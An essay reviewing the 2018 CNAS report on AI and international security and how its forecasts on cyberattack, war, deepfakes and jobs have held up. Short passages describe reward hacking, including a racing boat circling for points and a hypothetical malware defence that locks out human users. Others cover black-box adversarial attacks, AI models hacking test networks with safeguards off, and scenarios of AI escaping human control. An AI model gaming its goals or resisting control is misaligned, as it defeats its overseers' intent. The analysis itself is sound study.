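# The 2018 CNAS report "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" and its scenarios of future risk

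## What is the report, and what did its authors assume about AI?

On 10 July 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy, published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. Its six authors surveyed how armies, intelligence services, border police and diplomats could use artificial intelligence, and how it might affect economies, politics and public information. They described six possible outcomes for a country undergoing widespread automation, and warned of an "end of truth" in which recordings can no longer prove what happened. The report is exploratory. The authors wanted to help security officials begin to think about a fast-changing technology, and they gave no numerical probabilities for their scenarios.

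### The authors and the series

Paul Scharre directed CNAS's technology and national security programme. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, recalled at a March 2018 press briefing transcribed by CNAS that Scharre had earlier worked at the Pentagon and helped write its first policy on lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz was associate director of Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and had published *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* in May 2018. CNAS lists Horowitz and Gregory Allen as former adjunct senior fellows. It lists Edoardo Saravalle as a former researcher in its energy, economics and security programme, which probably explains why the report covers money laundering at such length. Kara Frederick belonged to Scharre's programme, according to CNAS's notice of a discussion the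 day after publication. Anthony Cho later worked on international economics at the National Security Council.

The views in the July 2018 report are its authors' own. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, according to its later report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers. The later report acknowledges Founders Pledge as a funder. The web edition of the 2018 report has no acknowledgements and identifies no funder.

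The July report is the middle one of three papers. Scharre and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018), the June primer, came out on 19 June and explains how AI works and how it fails. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the competition paper, by Horowitz, Elsa Kania, Allen and Scharre, followed on 25 July. It covers rivalry between states and contains the full list of recommendations. Work's preface to the June primer describes the material in all three papers as a single report, so CNAS may well have planned one document and split it. Anyone who reads only the July report will find very little on how the technology works and will miss most of the assumptions, which are in the June primer.

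### Washington in 2018

Two years earlier AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, a top player of the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. According to the June primer, it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none. In July 2017 China's State Council issued its "Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". Scharre and Horowitz say the plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. *The Future of Destruction*, an article from the US military information centre HDIAC, cites the plan as grounds for concern about rivals.

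The Pentagon was already using the technology in Project Maven, its programme for analysing drone video. Neural networks classified images so that people could cope with the volume of footage. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* reported in April 2018 that algorithms designed to speed up target identification were being used in operations in Iraq and Syria.

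CNAS launched a task force on AI and national security on 15 March 2018. Work and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it, and Scharre was its executive director. At the launch briefing, Scharre listed the task force's concerns: American leadership in research, use of AI by the federal government, malicious uses, safe and lawful use, and how the country would "weather this period of economic and societal change". The second half of the July report covers that last concern at length.

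Allen had already written about the subject in 2017, in a study with Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. The study drew lessons from four military technologies: nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech. Allen and Chan proposed that policy aim to keep the American lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce catastrophic risk. The CNAS series a year later kept much of that agenda but used a different comparison for AI.

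### What the report contains and how the authors worked

The first half of the July report covers direct uses of AI by security agencies under seven headings: cybersecurity, information security, financial statecraft, defence, intelligence, homeland security, and diplomacy with humanitarian work. In illicit finance, for example, banks often work by fixed rules, such as automatically reporting any transaction over $10,000, and criminals learn to stay under the limit. A learning system could look for the pattern that such evasion leaves and connect the people behind it. The report cites a compliance firm whose AI tools found a correlation between one type of fraud and users who had changed their browser language, a clue that financial investigators did not traditionally use. It also includes a suggestion from Gary Shiffman, who ran a data science company, that a system could learn from data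 in one country and carry its algorithms to the next, leaving the data where privacy law requires it to stay.

AI can help intelligence agencies sort through far more material than human analysts can read, but facial recognition and large surveillance systems make it harder for their own officers to operate under an alias.

The second half of the report makes a causal argument about AI's indirect effects. According to the report, automation changes who earns what, and displaced or newly disadvantaged workers protest, which can feed nationalism and, in the worst case, civil war or authoritarian rule. Populations that blame other countries for their losses make international conflict more likely. The report also links economic growth to military power, since no state can keep a leading military for long with a declining economy. This half includes the six economic scenarios and the pages on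 forged recordings and on propaganda as a tool of authoritarian government.

The report surveys existing literature and gives illustrative examples. On jobs, for instance, the authors cited widely different published estimates without choosing between them. They built no forecasting model, and their only calculation combined existing figures on automation with the ages of workers in each sector. They said predicting the information environment was impossible and discussed only challenges that "one can anticipate based on existing technology".

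This was a reasonable way to introduce officials to a new subject, but it makes it hard to judge the report's accuracy, because a scenario without a date or a probability cannot turn out false. It also ties the analysis to the AI systems of 2018.

### AI as a new kind of electricity

Economists call a technology like electricity, which changes many industries instead of serving one use, a general-purpose technology. The CNAS authors preferred "enabling" and meant much the same. The competition paper describes AI as "more akin to electricity or the combustion engine" than to a nuclear device or a battleship. Horowitz had made this comparison in May, and the June primer adds the steam engine. The July report calls AI "an enabling technology" and quotes Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, on the next 10,000 startups: "Take X and add AI."

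If AI resembles electricity, its effects will not be confined to one weapon or agency, so it makes sense to list many uses. Its indirect effects may also outweigh the direct ones, just as industrialisation changed the balance of power by changing which countries were rich. Scharre and Horowitz compare the data used in machine learning to the coal that fuelled steam engines and the oil that fuelled combustion engines, so countries with the best data, computing resources and skilled people should pull ahead. They also expected the AI revolution to "take decades to unfold".

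Much of this still looks right. Powerful models do not make a country rich or safe until people put them to use, and a commentary in The Center Square (July 2025), which CNAS republished in part, complained that AI lacked thoughtful strategies for deployment and adoption. The analogy is weaker on another point, because many AI systems, unlike an electric motor, have a goal and choose for themselves how to reach it. The primer's own list of failures largely covers what happens when systems do this.

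### Narrow systems and how they fail

Narrow AI is skilled at one kind of task and cannot carry that skill over to others. In their primer, Scharre and Horowitz contrast it with a person who makes coffee, takes a work call and then puts shoes on a toddler. Their evidence comes mostly from games. In 2014 a single DeepMind learning algorithm played more than half of 49 Atari games at or above roughly human level, but engineers had to train it separately for each game because learning a new one erased what it had learned before. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it also had to be trained separately for each. Scharre and Horowitz note one sign of change from February 2018, when DeepMind trained one system on 30 tasks in a simulated environment and practice at some tasks improved its performance on others.

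The two authors reasoned that narrow AI systems are brittle. A system that does not understand its wider context cannot detect when that context has changed, so its performance may drop from excellent to useless without warning. They thought this was especially serious for armed forces, which cannot rehearse a real war and might discover the fault only in combat.

Reward hacking is a different kind of failure, in which a system does what its goal literally specifies but not what its designers intended. The report's example is a boat-racing game. The designers wanted a program that would win races, but they gave it a score to maximise, and a boat could earn points by hitting targets along the course. Some targets in mid-course renewed themselves after each hit, so a boat that circled through them enough times earned more points than it could by completing the course. The program learned to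 keep circling and never finish.

The two authors apply the example to security. A program told to keep malware off a network might do so by taking the computers offline or by locking out the human users, who introduce much of the malware.

An enemy can deliberately cause an AI system to fail. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle and, with a few black and white stickers, a stop sign for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An attacker without access to the target's code or training data can observe how it responds, train a local imitation on those responses, find an input that fools the imitation, and use the same input on the original. Scharre and Horowitz reported that nobody had a workable defence against such attacks.

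Accidents can also happen when two systems interact, even if each works as intended. In 2011, two automated pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook to about $23.7 million. In finance, regulators have installed circuit breakers that suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, and on one day in 2015 these tripped more than 1,200 times. The worry is that rival military systems in cyberspace could trigger each other in the same way, faster than anyone could intervene.

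Only some of these failures depend on narrowness. As the primer explains it, brittleness does, so a system with broader understanding should be less brittle. The boat's problem was a badly chosen goal, and a more capable program would have found the loop sooner.

### The scenario that is missing

The assumption that AI systems were narrow was correct in 2018, but it stopped describing the systems that mattered about five years later. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and that GPT-5 in 2025 managed tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 also scored 85 percent on a test of PhD-level questions, up from GPT-4's 36 percent. Another general-purpose OpenAI model, o3, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems, and later models have gone further.

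The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work in many fields. Scharre opens *The AGI Moment*, which CNAS published in September 2026, by writing that general-purpose capabilities "continue to march toward human-level performance". In a paper on international security, OpenAI notes that specialised systems are already changing warfare, but adds that specialised functions are giving way to more general systems.

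At the end of their June primer, Scharre and Horowitz call progress towards general-purpose AI "one key variable" in a highly uncertain future, along with progress on safety. Three weeks later, they and their four co-authors published six scenarios, none of which depends on progress towards general-purpose AI. Even the bleakest, mass unemployment, starts from narrow AI. The omission follows from their method of reasoning from existing technology, but it limits the scenarios in two ways. First, the hope that displaced workers will retrain assumes there will still be work for them to do, which is a much safer assumption with narrow AI than with general-purpose AI. Second, no scenario includes AI systems that escape human control.

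By November 2025, CNAS was publishing very different analysis. Egan and colleagues list "potential loss of control" alongside automated cyberattacks and biological risks. They argue that the government should prepare contingency plans for AI risk scenarios before the evidence is complete, because effective safeguards take time to develop and waiting for a threat to materialise fully risks a catastrophic incident. They also give examples of AI progress that was faster than experts had forecast. In 2022, a group of forecasters and specialists put the chance of an AI winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, and a Google system did so. Most virologists in a survey expected no model to surpass a top virology team until after 2030, but o3 matched top virologists by 2025. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* went further. It assumed a world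 in which general AI is imminent or already exists, and listed large-scale loss of control among five ways general AI could shift power between the United States and China.

Some commentary carried by CNAS is more reserved, such as a 2025 piece in The Dispatch which argues that nobody knows whether general AI is possible and recommends humility, while still favouring prudent steps now. That uncertainty is a fair reason to withhold a forecast, but it would not have been a good reason to leave a seventh scenario out of the 2018 report, which gave no probabilities for the other six.

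## What did it expect in cyberattack, war and propaganda, and what happened?

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" was about narrow AI systems, but most of what it expected in cyber operations has happened, largely through general-purpose models. Its expectations about war were right in direction but too vague to assess precisely. On propaganda, it foresaw how good forgeries would become, but there is much less evidence of the collapse of shared belief that it warned about.

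### Software flaws and cyberattacks

The best-known demonstration of automated hacking in 2018 was a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held in August 2016. Machines following hand-written rules attacked each other's software while repairing their own. The CNAS report predicted that machine learning would do this work better. Testers traditionally look for flaws by feeding a program randomly altered input until something breaks, which wastes most of the effort. A learning system can instead use earlier tests to predict where a flaw is likely. The report noted that this would help both attackers and defenders.

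"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" also predicted that AI would lower the skill an attacker needs. Unskilled hackers already ran programs that others had written, and AI could give small groups abilities that once required a large company or a state. Phishing would become more personal because software could tailor each message to its victim, and forged voices and video would extend the fraud to phone calls and video conferences.

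The strongest test of the first expectation comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

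The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do to a well-guarded company with the public version. But AISI had disabled the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol too, so their absence cannot explain why the newer models succeeded where it failed. The security company Irregular found a similar jump on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

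Whether small groups will get these abilities depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2025 these models trailed the leading ones in cyber skill by six to ten months. AISI has since measured a shorter lag, but warns that this does not predict whether open models will match the leading models' most recent jumps. Even a one-year lag would give little protection to an organisation that takes more than a year to replace its old software.

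The phishing forecast has proved largely accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants. Of those who received messages researched and written by AI, 54 percent clicked, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary spam. The video conference fraud has also happened. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a call on which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were faked.

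It is less clear what attackers have done with newly found software flaws. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for the year. Another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

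If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Google's analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Researchers at the network company Cisco estimated a milder increase, finding that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year while the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks grew 37 percent faster than before. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives the example of Microsoft's October release, which had 1,415 advisories, only one of them for a flaw that attackers had exploited.

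The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number registered. More organisations can now register flaws, so the total has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attacks. The absolute numbers are a safer guide, and they show exploitation growing, by most counts more slowly than discovery. They do not measure the damage each exploited flaw caused. For now, AI helps researchers find flaws more than it helps attackers use them, as a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

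### War and intelligence

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" expected armed forces to use AI first to interpret sensor data. Project Maven was already sorting drone video, and later systems were expected to combine several intelligence sources and point people to items of interest. The report also expected faster combat. When information arrives faster than commanders can absorb it, they have reason to let machines take certain actions at the front without waiting for approval. The report warned that this could reduce human control over the conduct of war, but did not estimate by how much or when.

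Maven has since grown from a video tool into a system for finding and managing targets. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the output of an Iraq war targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000. In Ukraine, pilots still choose the target, but software can steer a drone through the last stretch of its flight after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, wrote that this raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

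The clearest evidence of weakened human control comes from Gaza, in a form the CNAS report only partly anticipated. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers are right, a person can formally approve every strike while exercising very little judgement.

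These uses are substantial but not yet typical. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers the world "very early" in using military AI at scale, as opposed to experimenting with it.

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" predicted that AI would translate, transcribe, summarise and flag suspicious patterns for intelligence agencies, but that it "will not replace human intelligence analysts". The reason given was that AI systems read badly and lacked common sense. Agencies still employ analysts, so the prediction holds for now, but the reason mostly no longer applies, because current models read long documents well and can connect facts across them. Any case for keeping analysts now has to rest on other grounds, such as accountability or the risk that an enemy will deceive the system. Probasco's figures also suggest that "replace"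 was the wrong test, since a job can survive while most of the people doing it become unnecessary.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is the condition in which rival powers have no reason to strike first or escalate. The July report discusses it only briefly, in the passage on the pace of combat and in a question in its conclusion about shifts in the balance of power and the "attendant risks of conflict and miscalculation". It does not analyse nuclear deterrence.

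This was probably a division of labour. Horowitz and Scharre had already discussed a draft on the subject, written with the defence analyst Alexander Velez-Green, at a workshop in January 2018, six months before the report came out in July. The finished paper, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), starts from the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure of theirs, neither gains by attacking first. A country that doubts its second strike has more reason to accept risky automation, such as a system that launches by itself if the leadership is dead. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green therefore expected the most dangerous uses of AI to come from the least secure nuclear powers.

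"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" also described indirect ways AI could cause instability. AI could help find hidden missile launchers and submarines, or merely convince a rival that it could. An advantage in conventional war could push the weaker side to rely more on its nuclear weapons. But the report said well-designed automation could also reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide, so the effect would depend on how AI was used.

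Horowitz's 2026 article still focuses on the second strike and adds a theory about trust. People tend at first to trust a new technology more than its performance justifies, and they stop checking its output. Later, often after accidents, they trust it too little. With experience, their trust comes closer to matching its performance. Horowitz thinks the first period is the most dangerous for nuclear warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust the machine might have passed the warning on. AI would not necessarily have been more reliable, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from and designers would have to train it on simulations.

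Too much distrust is also harmful, because a military that refuses to use a good algorithm loses time it might have gained by detecting a launch sooner or exposing a false alarm.

Horowitz is sceptical of some of the more alarming claims. An attacker who locates a mobile launcher must still pass its location to a weapon that can arrive before the launcher moves, and must do this for all of the enemy's launchers at once. Tracking submarines across an ocean would need very large numbers of sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. Militaries also want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them. However, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated, AI-based nuclear response system. Their concern for the American deterrent fits the theory, but the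 United States has one of the most secure second strikes in the world.

There is not enough evidence to settle any of this. Horowitz says the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage to measure its effect on stability. His article, much like the 2018 scenarios, also covers only algorithms built for a specific task and leaves out general-purpose AI.

### The argument for an "end of truth"

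The July report's best-known warning starts with cheap forgery. AI could already imitate a person's voice from recordings, and imitating people on video was becoming possible. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped the Associated Press detect forged images, called the contest between forgers and authenticators an "arms race". The report said that authentication was ahead in 2018 but losing its lead, and that forgeries might fool even experts within a few years.

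Recordings would then no longer serve as proof. "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" uses Watergate as an example. After two years of investigative reporting, President Nixon still had the Senate support he needed to stay in office. He lost it over a tape on which he could be heard approving the cover-up. Nobody could plausibly call the tape a fake, because realistic fakes were practically impossible. If convincing fakes were possible, a president in the same position could deny everything.

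Finally, if no recording can settle an argument, people fall back on their own faction's news sources and version of events, and democratic debate loses the common facts it needs. The report presented blockchain or similar technology as a hope for certifying where a recording came from, but expressed doubt that it would mature in time or overcome people's habit of believing what they see.

That last doubt is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. A public that believes whatever it sees has a different problem from one that believes no recording at all, so the two problems need separate tests. Forgers exploit the public's belief in recordings, but a guilty politician benefits from disbelief, because real evidence is easier to dismiss as forged when forgeries are common. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

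### Can people still recognise a forgery?

"Artificial Intelligence and International Security" predicted that deepfakes were "likely less than five years away" from fooling the untrained ear and eye, which means before July 2023. Few of the report's other forecasts have a date.

For voices, a study published a few weeks after the deadline provides good evidence. *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people, who recognised forged speech 73 percent of the time, even though they knew some of the clips were fake. Two years later, *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people identified a cloned voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. When they compared the clone with the real speaker, they took the two for the same person in about 80 percent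 of cases.

In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (2024), Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on several kinds of forgery. People's overall accuracy in detecting fakes was about 55 percent, not reliably better than guessing, and only slightly higher for video. The forecast was right, and for voices it came true close to the predicted date. Outside the laboratory nobody tells people to look for a fake, so they probably do worse.

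The companion forecast, about experts, has not come true in the same way. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on forgeries that had circulated online. The performance of open-source detectors fell by about half compared with older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Experts in that study could still identify forgeries, but there are few of them, and a false recording can reach millions of people before one examines it.

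### Do recordings still count as proof?

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the Watergate fear almost directly in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), published in the American Political Science Review. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real political scandals through text or video, then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When the scandal was reported in text, the lie raised support for the politician and helped them more than an apology or silence. It was largely ineffective against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media.

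So text lost force as evidence in the way the CNAS report warned that recordings would, while video kept most of its force. This is the best evidence against the "end of truth", but the researchers finished before convincing AI video became widely available. Viewers who have since seen hundreds of good forgeries may be readier to accept a denial, so the experiments should be repeated.

Evidence for the theory from elections is mixed. Two days before Slovakia's vote in September 2023, a recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the election. Both said it was fake. Šimečka's party lost, and many commentators blamed the recording, but Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argue that this ignores the country's existing deep distrust and pro-Russian politics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024),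 in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of their cases. In the others, the makers could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

Politicians have tried to exploit the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had faked the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it, so journalists could refute the claim within hours. Private events are much harder to corroborate in this way. The Nixon tape recorded a private conversation, and the Slovak recording supposedly did too. The worry in the July report seems most justified for secret recordings like these, which have no independent witnesses.

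The war in Ukraine offers some support for the worry that deepfakes would make people doubt real footage. In March 2022, a forged video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, but it was so crude that few people seem to have believed it. *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine Our Epistemic Trust?* (John Twomey and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter posts about deepfakes in the Russian invasion and found users dismissing genuine footage as fake. The Twitter data cannot show how common this was among the wider public.

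Certification of genuine recordings, the remedy hoped for in the report, arrived late, as the report suggested it might, and reaches few viewers. Technology and media companies have agreed on a standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed record to a file showing how someone made or edited it. It uses digital signatures and does not need the blockchain envisaged in the report. Many AI tools now add these records, but platforms remove them or do not display them. For *We Uploaded a Fake Video to 8 Social Apps*, the Washington Post (2025) posted an AI video with such a record, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real, in a description they had to open. Most genuine recordings also lack these records, so a missing one does not show that a video is fake.

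### Influence in a few hands

The July report said that AI tools "could enable small numbers of people to wield outsize political influence" through governments, companies or other groups, because the tools work at scale without much labour. To show how much labour propaganda can take, it cited China, where the government was reportedly posting about 448 million social media comments a year. If software can write such comments, a much smaller organisation can produce as many. The report warned that this could erode democratic institutions and allow new forms of authoritarian rule. It also predicted that a few platforms would gain power, since those companies hold the data and decide which content to promote.

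*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested part of this with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with AI models changed political opinions, and the way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more than its size. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This suggests that effective persuasion does not require the largest models or budgets. However, the researchers paid people to take part, while a propagandist has to find an audience. Platforms largely control who gets one, so the CNAS report's point about platforms seems at least as important as its point about cheap content.

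Horowitz describes another way AI could concentrate power. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order or join a coup. With robotic forces, a small group of loyalists at a central post could do what once took thousands of people in the field. The July report discusses military robots and authoritarian rule in separate halves, and never considers how an autocrat might use such an army.

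## Which economic futures did it describe, and which resemble the present?

The American economy of late 2026 does not closely match any of the six futures in the July report. It has neither mass unemployment nor abundance for everyone. The nearest matches are rising inequality and a version of generational dislocation in which the young lose out, though the report predicted that they would adapt most easily. AI has so far had little effect on total employment, an outcome none of the six scenarios describes.

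### Six outcomes without dates

CNAS gave each scenario a few sentences at most, and set no tests for recognising it. Reasonable tests are easy to propose.

| Scenario | Mechanism | What would count as seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | AI raises productivity so much that everyone becomes richer, including displaced workers | Fast growth, with rising incomes even for people who lost jobs to AI |
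| Rising inequality | Displaced workers find new jobs, but capital earns more and labour less | Low unemployment, weak wages and a falling labour share |
| Resource curse | A country grows rich from AI but its people live no better, even with a basic income | High national income beside stagnant health, education or well-being |
| Luddite's revenge | Machines eliminate jobs and no new ones replace them | High unemployment that persists while the economy grows |
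| Generational dislocation | Displaced workers lack the skills for new jobs until a generation with the right training takes over | Vacancies beside long-term unemployment, easing as younger workers arrive |
| Fall behind | A country resists AI or fails to use it, and keeps stability at the cost of growth | Low use of AI and slower growth than in similar countries |

A country could experience several of these scenarios at once. The wealthy could gain most while a generation of office workers struggles to retrain, and mass unemployment could coincide with bounty if the government shared out the proceeds. "Fall behind" differs from the other five because it includes a country's choice about AI as well as the result. The authors wrote that policy would affect the outcome, but did not say which policies would lead to which scenario.

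All six scenarios also assume a wave of disruption. *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil 2026), sorts current opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within roughly a decade, the "excited" expect it to create more work than it removes, and the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades. The Luddite's revenge scenario fits the alarmed view and the bounty scenario fits the excited view, but none of the six fits the patient view.

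The patient camp has since lost some of its evidence. In March 2026 the best AI agent completed only 4.17 percent of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3 percent in November. The camp's argument about slow adoption is stronger, since firms must still reorganise their work before they can use the models' abilities.

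### Scenarios with stated variables

Later scenario writers have been more explicit. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for a single year and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, so readers can see why two futures differ. The uncertainties are AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. AI is equally capable in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but in Open Frontier more people use it and more workers lose their jobs. The office left out British policy so that officials can test a policy against all five futures. One future, "Take-Off", includes AI systems that resist human control.

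*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, quantifies its assumptions. Its model multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use it for them. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for them 60 percent of the time, so AI is involved in 30 percent of all tasks. Other assumptions set how much more productive AI makes the work, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, how many new tasks arise for people, and how hard it is to change occupation.

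| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in management, professional, sales and office work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
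| Wages in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, the same technology could lead to prosperity or to rising inequality. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is a third larger, so workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI. The owners of capital receive the entire gain. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income that professional and office workers lost and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead. Korinek and colleagues say transfers on that scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

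Compensating the losers may sometimes leave little of the extra GDP to share. It took 84 percent when the researchers combined the substantial scenario's productivity gains with the extreme scenario's job disruption and assumed that capital would expand slowly.

Neither team gives probabilities, and the British scenarios also overlap. Later data can at least count against a scenario that has stated variables and a date. But the model's three paths hardly diverge before 2028, so 2026 figures cannot rule any of them out. The model also leaves out advances in robotics and the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs at once.

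### The job-loss estimates of 2018

The estimates CNAS cited varied widely, partly because they measured different things. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American workers had jobs that computers might be able to do by about 2030. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that automation would displace 400 million jobs worldwide by 2030 at the midpoint and 800 million at the high end, although it thought only about 5 percent of jobs could be automated completely. Forrester, a research company, expected 24.7 million jobs to be lost and 14 million created by 2027.

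Frey and Osborne estimated what share of American jobs machines might be able to do. Employers may take decades to automate those jobs, or may never do so. People often misread the figure as a forecast of unemployment, and as a forecast it looks badly wrong, since nothing like half of American jobs have gone. McKinsey's estimate is harder to check, because its deadline is still four years away and the total number of jobs could stay stable even if many displaced people had to find other work.

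McKinsey's current figures cover only the United States. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations (range six to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but only about one in seven of the workers in declining occupations could move with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential, so these figures show the skills mismatch that would cause generational dislocation.

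### Who would lose work first?

The July report calculated each age group's exposure to automation from McKinsey's estimates of the share of tasks that machines could do in each sector. Suppose 60 percent of an age group work in a sector where 70 percent of tasks are automatable, and the other 40 percent work in a sector where 30 percent are. The group scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 percent. In the real data the youngest workers scored highest, and the report concluded that automation was likely to hit them hardest.

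They said this was unsurprising because young people do more routine work. That may be true, but the calculation gives everyone in a sector the same score, so a 19-year-old cashier and the 50-year-old manager of the same shop count as equally exposed. It shows only that young people tend to work in sectors with many automatable tasks.

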